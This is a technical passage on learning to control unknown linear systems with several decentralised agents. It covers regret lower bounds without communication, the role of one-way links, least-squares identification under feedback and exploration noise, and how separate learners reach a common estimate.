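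The argument also depends on the agents knowing the cost formula but never seeing the cost they incur. If agent 1 could see it, agent 1 could apply 1 at the first step, and both agents could apply 0 at the second. The cost at the second step would then be $(1-a)^2$, from which agent 1 could immediately determine $a$. An observed shared cost would therefore serve as a communication channel.

### From two candidate systems to a linear bound

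Dropping the second square from the cost can only lower it, so

$$\text{Regret}(T) \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(u_1(t-1) - a^t\big)^2.$$

Now consider two candidates, $a = 0$ and $a = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is some number between 0 and 1. Agent 1 applies the same inputs in both cases. Its regret in the worse case is at least the average of the two regrets, and for each $t$, writing $u$ for $u_1(t-1)$, the average is

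$$\tfrac12 u^2 + \tfrac12\big(u - \alpha^t\big)^2 = \Big(u - \frac{\alpha^t}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{\alpha^{2t}}{4} \ge \frac{\alpha^{2t}}{4}.$$

The best compromise is to aim halfway between the two targets, and even that leaves a quarter of the squared distance between them. Adding up the steps gives

$$\max_{a\in\{0,\alpha\}} \text{Regret}(T) \ge \frac{\alpha^2\big(1-\alpha^{2(T-1)}\big)}{4(1-\alpha^2)}.$$

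As $\alpha$ approaches 1, every term of the sum approaches $1/4$, so the total approaches $(T-1)/4$. Over 1,000 steps, no rule for agent 1 can guarantee a regret below about 250 for every $a$.

If agent 1 knows that $a$ is not negative, it can achieve this guarantee by always applying $1/2$ while agent 2 always applies 1. Since $a^t$ lies between 0 and 1, agent 1's action is always within $1/2$ of it, so the regret is at most $(T-1)/4$.

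### The worst system depends on the horizon

The theorem shows that for each algorithm and each horizon $T$ there is a bad value of $a$, which can change with $T$. It does not identify a single system on which every algorithm has linear regret.

If both agents always apply 0, the regret is $a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(T-1)}$, which never exceeds $a^2/(1-a^2)$.

| Value of $a$ | Regret at $T = 1{,}000$ | Regret at $T = 100{,}000$ | Limit for any $T$ |
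|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.999 | 432 | 499 | 499 |
| 0.99999 | 989 | 43,200 | 50,000 |

The regret in every row eventually levels off, so the average excess cost of "always 0" goes to zero on any one of these systems. To keep the regret proportional to $T$, an adversary would have to move $a$ closer to 1 as the horizon grows, with $1-a$ shrinking roughly like $1/T$.

The rule with the best guarantee does much worse on a fixed system. For $a = 0.9$, always applying $1/2$ gives a regret of 245 after 1,000 steps and about 25,000 after 100,000 steps, because agent 1 keeps aiming at $1/2$ long after the target has fallen to zero. A designer has to choose between a small loss on each fixed system and a better guarantee over all of them.

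Single-agent theory usually restricts the systems that a worst-case statement covers. Simchowitz and Foster point out that one such restriction is an upper bound on the Riccati solution $P$, which measures the cost of starting a system away from zero. In the example, system 2 on its own has $P = 1/(1-a^2)$, which grows without bound as $a$ approaches 1. If $P$ is at most 100, the regret of "always 0" is at most $P - 1 = 99$ at every horizon, and the linear bound no longer holds.

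*Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) proves a single-agent lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ even though it takes the worst case only over a small ball of systems around a given one. In the example, the same kind of worst case over a ball around $a = 0.9$ that stops short of 1 gives only a constant. The single-agent $\sqrt T$ lower bound therefore holds near ordinary systems, while the linear lower bound in this example comes from the edge of the range of $a$.

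### What changes when the noise is put back

The example also lies slightly outside the model of Asghari and colleagues, which gives both systems random noise of variance 1 and requires a positive cost for every nonzero input. The proof leaves out the noise for simplicity, and its cost is zero whenever $u_1 = 0.5\,u_2$. The missing noise is more serious than the missing input cost, which is harmless because adding a small cost on each input can only raise the regret of an uninformed team.

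With noise, $x_2$ keeps fluctuating with a variance that approaches $1/(1-a^2)$. Agent 1 cannot follow these fluctuations even if it knows $a$, so the best average cost rises from 0 to $1 + 1/(1-a^2)$, or 6.26 for $a = 0.9$. Relative to this average, "always 0" has a negative expected regret for every $a$ other than 0, about $-24$ over a long run for $a = 0.9$. This is because both states start at 1, closer together than the noise later keeps them, so the early steps have lower costs than average.

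The lower bound holds again if the agents are compared with informed agents that start from the same state and run for the same $T$ steps. The noise then adds the same amount to both sides and cancels, which again leaves the sum of $(u_1(t-1)-a^t)^2$, plus any mismatch between the inputs. The example then measures a start-up loss. The agents know where system 2 began, but agent 1 does not know how fast that system is moving away from its starting point.

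### Without a link, each agent needs only its own system

The loss is confined to the start because, in the optimal law for known systems, only the gains on the common estimate depend on both systems' coefficients, and without communication that estimate shrinks to zero. The private gain $\tilde K_n$ depends on system $n$ alone. In the constructed example with cost $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 1.8\,x_1x_2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$, the slowest-shrinking part of the common estimate is multiplied by 0.73 at each step. After 20 steps it is below 0.2% of its starting size, and from then on neither agent needs the other's coefficients.

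An agent could even ignore the common estimate from the beginning and apply $\tilde K_n x_n$. If both states start at 1 in that example, the expected extra cost is about 0.10 in total, however long the system runs. In the example from the proof, both private gains are zero, so this rule is the same as "always 0". The rule's loss is large there when $a$ is close to 1 because the common estimate, $a^t$, then decays slowly.

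This suggests a way to learn without messages, although Asghari and colleagues do not propose it. Each agent runs a single-agent learner on its own system, using only its own blocks of $Q$ and $R$. Suppose that both states start at zero, the noise is symmetric, and the learners use least squares. Nothing connects the two systems, so their states are independent, and the average of any product of the two is the product of their averages. Each average is zero, because reversing the sign of all the noise reverses the states but leaves the least-squares estimates unchanged. The cross terms in the cost therefore add nothing on average.

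The appendix of the paper shows that without communication the best average cost is the sum of the two single-agent costs. The expected regret is then the sum of two single-agent regrets, each of order $\sqrt T$ if the agent starts with a stabilising gain. This is an inference from the optimal law, not a published theorem, but it fits a known benchmark. *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control* (2024), which studies fleets of similar systems with separate costs, gives regret of order $\sqrt{d_x d_u^2 T}$ for an agent that learns its own system alone. In that setting, communication speeds up learning but is not required for it.

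Regret against the no-link target does not count what a link could have saved.

### What a one-way link changes

If agent 1 sends its state to agent 2 at every step, the noise in system 1 keeps entering the information that both agents share. The common estimate therefore never dies out, and neither does the part of the control law that depends on both systems. Each agent's best input then depends on the other's coefficients for as long as the system runs.

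A constructed example shows the consequences for both agents. Let

$$x_1(t+1) = 0.9\,x_1(t) + u_1(t) + w_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = b\,u_2(t) + w_2(t),$$

with noise of variance 1 and cost $(x_1+x_2)^2 + u_1^2$. Agent 2's input is free, to keep the arithmetic short, and a very small cost on it would barely change the numbers.

Without a communication link, agent 2 has no useful information about $x_1$ and does nothing. Agent 1 applies $-0.538\,x_1$, and the average cost is 2.484. If agent 2 receives $x_1$ and $b = 1$, agent 2 can cancel the predictable part of agent 1's next state by applying $-0.9\,x_1$ while agent 1 does nothing, and the average cost falls to 2.

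Agent 2 needs to know that the coefficient is 0.9 to do this. If its estimate is 0.8, a tenth of $x_1$ remains uncancelled, which adds a loss of about 0.053 at every step. Unlike the start-up loss in the proof, this loss continues until agent 2 corrects its estimate. It can do so because it receives $x_1$ at every step and can estimate the coefficient from successive values. Asghari and colleagues prove that regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, is possible when system 1 is unknown, system 2 is known, and agent 1 sends its state to agent 2. In their algorithm, both agents compute the same estimate from the information they share.

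The sender, agent 1, is worse off if it does not know the system of the receiver, agent 2. Suppose that agent 1 does not know whether $b$ is 1 or 0. If $b = 0$, agent 2's actions have no effect, and agent 1 should return to the rule $-0.538\,x_1$. But agent 1 sees only its own state, which looks the same in both cases, so it cannot learn $b$ from any amount of data. The table shows the loss per step for three rules, assuming that agent 2 knows both $b$ and agent 1's rule and responds optimally.

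| Agent 1's rule | Loss per step if $b = 1$ | Loss per step if $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1 = 0$ | 0 | 3.78 |
| $u_1 = -0.538\,x_1$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| $u_1 = -0.329\,x_1$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Every rule for agent 1 has a loss of at least about 0.16 in one of the two cases. To keep its loss small when $b = 1$, agent 1 must use little input, but then its state grows and its loss is large in the other case. Regret is therefore linear on at least one of two fixed systems, even with noise and with both systems far from any edge. This failure is stronger than the one in the published proof, and it occurs only because of the link. Without the link, agent 1's best rule is $-0.538\,x_1$ whatever the value of $b$.

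### Who must hear about which system

Asghari and colleagues extend both halves of their result to $N$ agents, each with its own system and all sharing one cost. If system $n$ is unknown and at least one other agent does not receive agent $n$'s state, no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than $T$ on every instance. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors is possible if every agent with an unknown system sends its state to all the others, even if the agents with known systems send nothing.

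As a checklist for a planned network, this gives:

1. List the systems whose coefficients the agents do not know.
2. For each system on the list, check that its agent's state reaches every other agent at every step. The theorem assumes exact states that arrive without delay.
3. Leave out links from the agents of known systems, unless their states would lower the cost enough to justify them.
4. Where a required link is missing, find out whether the loss would be permanent. By the reasoning above, an agent that shares only the starting states with the others has a start-up loss. An agent that exchanges fresh information with the owner of an unknown system, but cannot observe that system, can lose a fixed amount at every step.

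The first three items follow from the theorems, and the fourth is again an inference. The published example is a platoon of vehicles that must keep fixed distances from each other. Each vehicle's position is the state of its own system, and its velocity is the input. If only the lead vehicle's dynamics are unknown, that vehicle must send its position to all the followers, which takes nine one-way links in a platoon of ten. If the dynamics of all ten vehicles are unknown, the platoon needs 90 links, although ten broadcasts per step would also work.

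### Bounds since 2020

Later work has mostly assumed some communication and studied how low the regret can be. *Learning Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators with $\sqrt{T}$ Regret* (Ye, Chi and colleagues, 2022) requires communication only at the beginning. In the first phase, every agent applies random inputs and sends its states and inputs to a central agent, which estimates $A$ and $B$ and returns the estimates. The agents then work without the central agent, each using only the information that its place in the network allows. For partially nested structures and stable systems, the expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. The model includes two separate systems with no link during the second phase. The states start at zero, so the start-up loss in the proof of the impossibility theorem does not arise.

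Results for networks of separate learners rely on a permanent communication graph. *Regret Analysis of Distributed Online LQR Control for Unknown LTI Systems* (2021) assumes that every agent can reach every other through the graph, and bounds each agent's regret by order $T^{2/3}\log T$. In *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026), the agents have identical, separate systems and also exchange information over a network, and each agent's regret grows more slowly than $T$.

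The newer lower bounds concern a single agent. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of states when a system has fewer inputs than states. It also finds qualitatively matching upper bounds when the candidate systems stay a fixed distance from being uncontrollable, so here too the worst case depends heavily on the range of systems allowed. According to *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026), the $\sqrt T$ rate is still the best possible in the worst case for one agent, though the paper obtains much slower growth for some problems in which certain inputs are not penalised. Ye and colleagues note that the single-agent lower bound also applies to decentralised learners. As of late 2026 there appears to be no newer lower bound specific to learners that never communicate, including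 for the case with noise and a limited range of systems, which remains unsettled.

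## Estimating the whole system while other agents are acting

In the previous section's models, each agent had its own single-input system. When several agents act on the same state, an agent must work out how much of each change came from the system and how much from the others. The usual method is least squares, which works well for one controller whose inputs vary enough. With several controllers, what one agent can learn also depends on how the others behave.

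### Least squares from a single run

Stack the state and every agent's input into one list, $z(t)$. The system equation becomes $x(t+1) = [A\;\;B]\,z(t) + w(t)$, and least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared prediction error:

$$[\hat A\;\;\hat B] = \Big(\sum_t x(t+1)\,z(t)'\Big)M^{-1}, \qquad M = \sum_t z(t)\,z(t)'.$$

Substituting the system equation into the least-squares estimate gives an estimation error of $\big(\sum_t w(t)z(t)'\big)M^{-1}$. One long run is enough, even though each state depends on the one before, because $w(t)$ is independent of everything in $z(t)$. For each state variable, the covariance of the errors in its coefficients is about the noise variance times $M^{-1}$. If some linear combination of state and inputs stays at zero for the whole run, the data matrix $M$ has no inverse, and infinitely many systems fit the data equally well.

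The agent doesn't have to store the run. Ouyang and colleagues update the estimate after every step. If the noise variance is 1, $\Sigma = M^{-1}$ and $\hat\theta$ holds the coefficients for one state variable, the estimate changes by

$$\frac{\Sigma z\,\big(x(t+1) - \hat\theta' z\big)}{1+z'\Sigma z}.$$

This is the prediction error times a weight that is large in directions where the agent has little data. Their agent draws a new system when the determinant of $\Sigma$ has halved or when the current episode has lasted longer than the previous one.

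### Confusing the system with the other agent

The rest of this section uses one constructed case:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b_1u_1(t) + b_2u_2(t) + w(t),$$

with $a = b_1 = b_2 = 1$, noise variance 1 and cost $x^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$. Agent 2 applies $u_2 = K_2x$ with $K_2 = -0.5$, and agent 1 applies its best reply, $-0.291\,x$. To keep the attention on agent 2, suppose that agent 1 already knows $b_1$. Otherwise it would have to add noise to its own input to learn it, as a single agent does.

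If agent 1 cannot see $u_2$, it estimates $a + b_2K_2 = 0.5$. After 10,000 steps the standard error is only about 0.01, but the estimate still combines the system's dynamics with agent 2's feedback. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) calls the result of identifying one control loop while another is running an "equivalent plant", because it contains the other loop's controller. Control engineers often use equivalent plants on purpose when they design controllers one after another. To get the full system, they have to invert the whole matrix of measured responses at each frequency, because inverting it entry by entry gives a very different answer when the loops interact.

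Observing $u_2$ is not enough to identify $a$ and $b_2$. Since $u_2$ is always $-0.5\,x$, every pair $(a, b_2)$ with $a - 0.5\,b_2 = 0.5$ predicts the same next state. The table shows four such pairs, the gains that would be best if each were true, and the loss from using those gains on the actual system.

| Pair $(a, b_2)$ | Best gains for agents 1 and 2 | Loss per step on the true system |
|---|---|---|
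| (0.5, 0) | −0.266, 0 | 0.958 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | −0.377, −0.302 | 0.009 |
| (1, 1), the truth | −0.366, −0.366 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2) | −0.262, −0.525 | 0.042 |

The ambiguity comes from the feedback. If agent 2 applied random inputs, least squares would recover both coefficients. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) also shows, with a small example, that parameters that are identifiable without a controller can become unidentifiable with one, depending on what the engineer knows about the controller and which inputs can be excited.

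To compute the best reply to agent 2's present rule, all agent 1 needs to know about the effect of $x$ is the value 0.5. It needs $a$ and $b_2$ separately to compute the jointly best pair of rules. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), players do not know that others exist. Each sees the state and its own inputs, fits a model that omits everyone else's inputs, and uses its own scale of exploration noise. Each also estimates the noise covariance, which in the constructed case would include any random part of agent 2's input.

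An agent that cannot see $u_2$ has a harder estimation problem when $K_2$ changes. Suppose agent 2 switches $K_2$ from $-0.5$ to $-0.8$ halfway through the run. The coefficient that agent 1 faces drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the old data no longer describe the system. Least squares on all the data gives about 0.35, which is wrong for both halves. For physical coefficients that jump at random times, Ouyang and colleagues restart the estimate from its initial distribution at growing intervals, and their regret grows more slowly than $T$ if jumps are rare enough. An agent could treat changes in its partner's rule the same way, although their theorem does not cover changes that depend on the agent's own actions.

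But if agent 1 sees $u_2$, the same switch helps it by giving it two equations, $a - 0.5\,b_2 = 0.5$ and $a - 0.8\,b_2 = 0.2$, which have only one solution. With 5,000 steps under each gain, the standard error of its estimate of $b_2$ is about 0.07.

### Exploration noise and what it costs

Agent 2 can also keep its gain and add noise, $u_2 = -0.5\,x + e$, where $e$ has variance $s^2$ and is independent of everything else. Then

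$$x(t+1) - u_1(t) = 0.5\,x(t) + b_2\,e(t) + w(t).$$

The noise $e$ is the only part of $u_2$ that $x$ does not determine, so $b_2$ has to be estimated from it alone. The variance of that estimate is about

$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{T s^2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the estimate of $b_2$ has a variance of 0.01, so its standard error is 0.1. The standard error of $a$ is about 0.05. The two errors are correlated and mostly cancel in $a - 0.5\,b_2$, which has a standard error of only 0.01.

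The noise adds about $2.4\,s^2$ to the cost per step, of which $s^2$ is for the input itself and $1.4\,s^2$ is for the disturbance it causes in later states. This totals about 240 over the 10,000 steps. If the agents then use the estimates to choose joint gains for another 10,000 steps, the estimation error adds only about 18, so they have explored too much. The two costs are equal, at between 60 and 70 each, when $s^2$ is a little under 0.003.

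The best $s^2$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and the total cost is proportional to $\sqrt T$, as for a single agent, but the constants depend on the system. If the agents don't know how long the run will last, they can shrink the variance in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$, as Mania and colleagues recommend.

Opponents face the same trade-off as teammates. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) studies two players with exactly opposed costs who do not know the dynamics. Its regret bound grows more slowly than $T$ and has separate terms for estimation error, exploration and the initial transient.

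### Who adds the noise and who has to see it

Agent 1 cannot estimate the whole system by adding noise only to its own input, because that noise moves the state but leaves $u_2$ exactly equal to $-0.5\,x$. The input $u_2$ must vary independently of $x$, and agent 1 must know about the variation.

| Agent 2 applies | Agent 1 sees, besides $x$ and $u_1$ | Agent 1 can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.5\,x$ | nothing | $a + b_2K_2$ |
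| $-0.5\,x$ | $u_2$ | $a + b_2K_2$ and $K_2$ |
| $-0.5\,x + e$ | nothing | $a + b_2K_2$, slightly less accurately |
| $-0.5\,x + e$ | $e$ | $a + b_2K_2$ and $b_2$ |
| $-0.5\,x + e$ | $u_2$ | $a$ and $b_2$ |

The fourth row needs no communication during the run. If the agents agree on a random seed beforehand, agent 1 can generate $e$ itself. It can then work out $a$ if it knows agent 2's gain, for example because both agents compute their gains from the same estimate. The next section explains how agents can ensure this.

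If both agents add the same random number to their inputs, the data determine only the sum $b_1 + b_2$. A correlation of $\rho$ between two noises of equal size multiplies the variance of each estimate by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5 for $\rho = 0.9$. The noises should therefore be independent but known to everyone who needs the estimates. Noise that an agent doesn't know about acts as a disturbance. With 100 agents, all coefficients equal to 1 and $s = 0.1$, the other 99 agents add 0.99 to a disturbance variance of 1, which nearly doubles the variance of an agent's estimates if it doesn't know their noise.

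Sensor errors and delays can provide excitation without deliberate noise. If agent 2 reads the state with a sensor error of standard deviation 0.2, its input contains noise of standard deviation 0.1, as much as the deliberate noise above. If it instead reacts with a delay of one step, $u_2(t) = -0.5\,x(t-1)$, then $u_2$ is no longer proportional to $x(t)$, and the standard error of $b_2$ after 10,000 steps is 0.017 without any exploration. The delay raises the average cost from 1.40 to 2.29, so it is not worth adding for this purpose, but it helps estimation in a network that already has delays.

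Pooling data from identical systems can also help identify their dynamics. In *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (2025), five agents with the same voltage-converter model identify it by exchanging information, without added noise, while a single converter needs random noise in its input. Pooling can help because each copy running under a different gain $K$ reveals a different value of $a + bK$.

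The study of dynamic networks, in which many measured signals drive each other, offers more general rules. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts, 2017) shows that under mild conditions a network is identifiable if every signal has its own external excitation or its own independent disturbance. In the constructed case, $u_2$ has neither until agent 2 adds noise. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the paper's five-signal example, three signals have disturbances and two have excitations. If two of the disturbances may be correlated and any signal may affect any other, the network is no longer identifiable, but it becomes identifiable again once the engineer knows which connections are absent. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) restores identifiability in an example by adding excitation at two more places.

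Exciting the whole network can be wasteful. *Allocation of Excitation Signals for Generic Identifiability of Linear Dynamic Networks* (2019) looks for the smallest number of excitation signals that makes a network identifiable. *A practical method for the consistent identification of a module* (2018) tested 18 combinations of excited signals and found that one well-chosen signal was enough to identify a connection. But choosing that signal may require knowledge of the whole network, which the agents are trying to learn.

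Ye and colleagues begin their method with a phase of random inputs, which avoids both this choice and the confusion between system and controller, as long as the system is stable on its own or under a known gain.

### When the missing information does not matter

Exploration is worth its cost only if the result would change what the agents do. The criterion by Liu from the first section, published in September 2026 and called controller identifiability, makes this idea precise. Take a known nominal system with best gain $K$, and consider a small change $(\Delta A, \Delta B)$. If the agents keep using $K$, the change is invisible exactly when

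$$\Delta A + \Delta B\,K = 0.$$

The criterion holds if the derivative of the best gain is zero along every invisible change. For such a change, the derivative is

$$-(R+B'PB)^{-1}\,\Delta B'\,P\,(A+BK),$$

which takes only a few matrix operations to check.

In the constructed case, both best gains are $-0.366$. While the agents use these gains, they cannot detect a one-unit increase in $b_2$ combined with a 0.366 increase in $a$, because the two changes cancel. Along this direction, the formula gives derivatives of $+0.134$ for agent 1's best gain and $-0.232$ for agent 2's. Both are nonzero, so the criterion fails and both agents have a reason to learn $b_2$.

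Regret grows like $\sqrt T$ if the criterion fails. If it holds, regret is bounded when the best gain has zero derivative in every direction and logarithmic otherwise. These are the best possible guarantees over all systems within a distance proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ of the nominal one, though the lower bounds assume a sufficiently smooth noise density.

When $A$ is invertible, the criterion holds only if no invisible change exists, that is, only if the agents can identify the whole system while using the best gain. This agrees with a 1986 result of Polderman on the need to identify the true parameters in adaptive control, and *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* connects that result to regret. Agents that already know $B$ meet the criterion, because any change in $A$ alone is visible.

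When $A$ is not invertible, some coefficients can remain unknown without harm. One of Liu's examples, with its two inputs given to two agents, is

$$x_1(t+1) = a\,x_1(t) + u_1(t) + w_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = b\,u_2(t) + w_2(t),$$

with cost $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$. The second system has no memory, so agent 2's best input is zero for every $b$. The agents never learn $b$ and do not need it. Estimating $a$ alone gives logarithmic regret.

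Liu's algorithm estimates only the visible part of the system and adds no exploration noise. In simulations of up to 16,384 steps, its cumulative loss grew roughly in proportion to $\log T$. The error in the full set of coefficients levelled off at the size of the invisible part, while the error in the gain kept falling.

These theorems assume one controller that sees the state and knows all the inputs. More changes are invisible to an agent that cannot see $u_2$, since even agent 2's exploration does not reveal $b_2$ to it. We can apply the same test to that agent's own gain to decide whether it needs the missing signal. This extension is an inference, and no theorem yet gives the resulting regret.

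### Estimating from partial measurements

Agents often see outputs rather than the state. If the system has no noise, a short history of outputs and inputs determines the state, so the agents can work with the history instead. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics*, use this to compute equilibria of a game from recorded data without first estimating $A$ and $B$. They put every recorded window of $L$ consecutive steps into a column of a matrix. The data are rich enough if the matrix has rank

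$$mL + n,$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs of all players together and $n$ is the number of states. In the constructed case without noise, a window of five steps needs rank 11. If $u_2$ is always $-0.5\,x$ and agent 1 varies its input freely, the rank is only 6. The recording must include every player's inputs, although the players do not have to coordinate their experiments.

Sensor noise biases least squares. Suppose agent 1 does not act, so that $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + w(t)$, and reads $x$ with an error of variance $1/3$. The variance of $x$ itself is $4/3$, so a fifth of the variance in the readings is error, and the least-squares estimate converges to 0.4 instead of 0.5. Van den Hof and colleagues correct such errors by correlating the readings with an instrumental variable, which is another measured signal whose error is independent. Here agent 1 can divide the covariance between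 its reading at $t+1$ and another agent's reading at $t-1$ by the covariance between its reading at $t$ and that same reading. The errors average out, and the ratio converges to 0.5. A system with many agents has many sensors, which makes such signals easier to find.

A disturbance that one agent sees and another does not can be much more harmful. Suppose the constructed system has an additional random disturbance $d(t)$, such as a gust of wind. Agent 2 measures it and applies $u_2 = -0.5\,x - 0.5\,d$. Agent 1 sees $x$ and $u_2$ but not $d$. Whenever agent 2 pushes down harder than $-0.5\,x$, the gust is pushing up by twice the extra amount. Least squares therefore gives $a = 0$ and $b_2 = -1$ instead of 1 and 1. Agent 1 would conclude that agent 2's input has the opposite of its true effect, and more data would make it more certain.

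Van den Hof and colleagues call such a disturbance a confounding variable. Measuring $d$ solves the problem. Agent 1 can also solve it if it knows the exploration noise in $u_2$, because it can then estimate $b_2$ from only the part of $u_2$ that comes from the noise. They also show that, to identify one connection in a network, an agent must measure a signal on every other path between the connection's two ends and on every loop through the output.

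Some information remains out of reach whatever the agents do. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, gives an example with two states:

$$z(t+1) = w_z(t), \qquad h(t+1) = \theta\,z(t) + u(t) + w_h(t).$$

The controller has a noisy measurement $y$ of $z$ but none of $h$, although $h$ enters the cost. Its best rule, $u = -\theta y/4$, depends on $\theta$, but the effect of $\theta$ never appears in its measurements, so no exploration can reveal $\theta$. If $\theta$ may be $1$ or $-1$, no rule can guarantee a loss below 0.25 per step. Liu proves that this failure cannot occur if the cost depends only on the inputs and the measured outputs, with known positive weights on all of them. Regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. Designers should therefore make sure that the sensors cover everything in the cost before tuning the exploration.

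The same paper gives a noise schedule that fits the difficulty of the problem. The controller works in blocks that double in length, and the noise variance in a block of length $N$ is proportional to $N^{-1/\rho}$. As two candidate systems become more alike, the available information and the difference between their best controllers both shrink, and $\rho$ measures how quickly the first shrinks compared with the second. When $\rho = 2$, this is the usual schedule and regret grows like $\sqrt T$. One example has $\rho = 3/2$ and regret of order $T^{1/3}$. When $\rho = 1$, regret is logarithmic.

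### Signs of poor identification

Small prediction errors don't prove that a model is good, because all the pairs in the first table predict equally well as long as agent 2 keeps its gain. An engineer can check the following instead.

1. Rescale the signals to comparable units and compute the eigenvalues of $M$. *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion* (2026), which estimates how neighbouring agents affect each other, proves that the coefficients in its linear parametrisation are recoverable exactly when the corresponding matrix has no zero eigenvalue. In the constructed case with $s = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the eigenvalues are about 13,200 and 80. Without exploration noise, the smaller one is zero.
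2. Do not plan with the estimate until the smallest eigenvalue is large enough. Simchowitz and Foster keep their initial stabilising gain until a bound on the squared error, based on this eigenvalue, is small enough. In the constructed case, the bound is about 2 at 95% confidence, while the actual expected squared error is about 0.0125. The eigenvalue is a useful guide, but the threshold from the proof is too strict for practice.
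3. Change one agent's gain for a short time and see whether the predictions still hold. If agent 2 switches to $-0.8$, the pair $(1, 1)$ predicts a coefficient of 0.2 and the pair $(0.9, 0.8)$ predicts 0.26.
4. Fit the model separately to successive parts of the run. A jump in the coefficient of $x$ suggests that an agent with unrecorded inputs has changed its rule, and that the older data should be discarded.
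5. Move the estimate by one standard error in its least certain direction and recompute the gains. In the constructed case, this changes $(a, b_2)$ from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.05, 1.1)$, and the gains from $-0.366$ each to $-0.357$ and $-0.393$. The resulting loss is about 0.0014 per step, so this estimate is good enough for control, even though $b_2$ is uncertain by 10%.

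## Making separate learners reach the same estimate

Agents that see different data, or whose algorithms draw different random numbers, arrive at different estimates of the dynamics. Each agent then plans an input for every agent but carries out only its own part, so the inputs they apply together come from different plans. This can cause problems even when each estimate is good enough for an agent acting alone.

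In the two-agent example constructed in the first section, the system is $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t) + w(t)$ with $a = 1$, and the cost is $x^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$. Agent 1 estimates that $a = 1$ and agent 2 estimates that $a = 1.1$. Neither observes the other's input, and each assumes that the other uses the same gain as it does.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed $a$ | 1 | 1.1 |
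| Own gain, also expected of the partner | −0.366 | −0.409 |
| Factor by which it expects the state to shrink | 0.268 | 0.282 |
| Actual factor | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Estimate of $a$ after unlimited data | 0.957 | 1.043 |

Agent 1 started with the right value but moves away from it because it attributes its partner's stronger input to the system. The immediate loss is only 0.005 per step, less than the 0.014 the team would lose if both agents believed 1.1. The lasting damage is to learning, because if the agents replan from their new estimates and again collect plenty of data, the gap shrinks by only about 15% per round and takes 14 rounds to fall from 0.1 to below 0.01.

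If both agents recorded the inputs that were actually applied, the gap between their estimates would close almost at once. For example, suppose each agent starts with a normal prior with variance 1, centered on its own belief. Both agents then average their starting beliefs with the same data, and their estimates differ by less than 0.001 after 100 steps.

Disagreement does more harm when the agents' roles differ between the candidate models. In another constructed case, both agents know that $a = 1$ and that only one of the two inputs works, but not which. In either candidate system, the best plan is for the agent whose input works to apply $-0.618\,x$ and for the other to do nothing. Suppose agent 1's input is the one that works, but agent 1 draws the candidate in which only agent 2's input works, and agent 2 draws the opposite one. Both agents then do nothing, and the state drifts uncontrolled.

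Agent 1 infers that agent 2 acted without effect and correctly concludes that its own input is the one that works. Agent 2 makes the same inference about agent 1 and wrongly concludes that its own input is the one that works. From then on both apply $-0.618\,x$. The state shrinks exactly as agent 2 expects, so its data remain consistent with its mistake, and its useless input adds 0.447 per step, or 28%, to the cost indefinitely. If both had drawn the same wrong candidate, both would have seen agent 2's input fail and switched to the right one.

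### The imaginary single-agent problem

Asghari and colleagues avoid such failures by having the agents run the same computation on the same data. They consider two separate systems with a shared cost. The agents know system 2 but not system 1, and only agent 1 sends its state. Their approach builds on the coordinator from the common-information method, which Arabneydi and Mahajan (2015) had already used for reinforcement learning in teams.

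Both agents imagine a single agent that controls the whole system

$$\bar x(t+1) = A\,\bar x(t) + B\,\bar u(t) + \begin{bmatrix} w_1(t)\\ 0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \bar x = \begin{bmatrix} x_1\\ \check x_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The cost matrices $Q$ and $R$ are the real ones. Imaginary system 1 has the same noise as real system 1, while imaginary system 2 has none. The state of imaginary system 2, $\check x_2$, is the common estimate of $x_2$, computed with estimated coefficients for system 1 instead of the true ones.

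The agents have to compute only $\check x_2$, because the imaginary $x_1$ is always the real one. Agent 1 applies exactly the input that the imaginary agent would choose for system 1, and nothing else affects that system. The agents can compute $\check x_2$ because they know system 2 and its imaginary version has no noise.

At each step, each agent does the following.

1. It gives the time, $x_1(t)$ and $\check x_2(t)$ to its own copy of a single-agent learning algorithm, which returns an estimate of $A_1$ and $B_1$.
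2. It combines this estimate with the known system 2 and solves the Riccati equation for the joint system. This gives the gain $K$, with a row $K_1$ for agent 1 and a row $K_2$ for agent 2.
3. Agent 1 applies $u_1 = K_1\bar x$. Agent 2 applies $u_2 = K_2\bar x + \tilde K_2(x_2 - \check x_2)$, where the last term corrects for what only agent 2 knows.
4. Agent 1 observes $x_1(t+1)$ and sends it to agent 2.
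5. Both compute $\check x_2(t+1) = A_2\check x_2(t) + B_2K_2\bar x(t)$.

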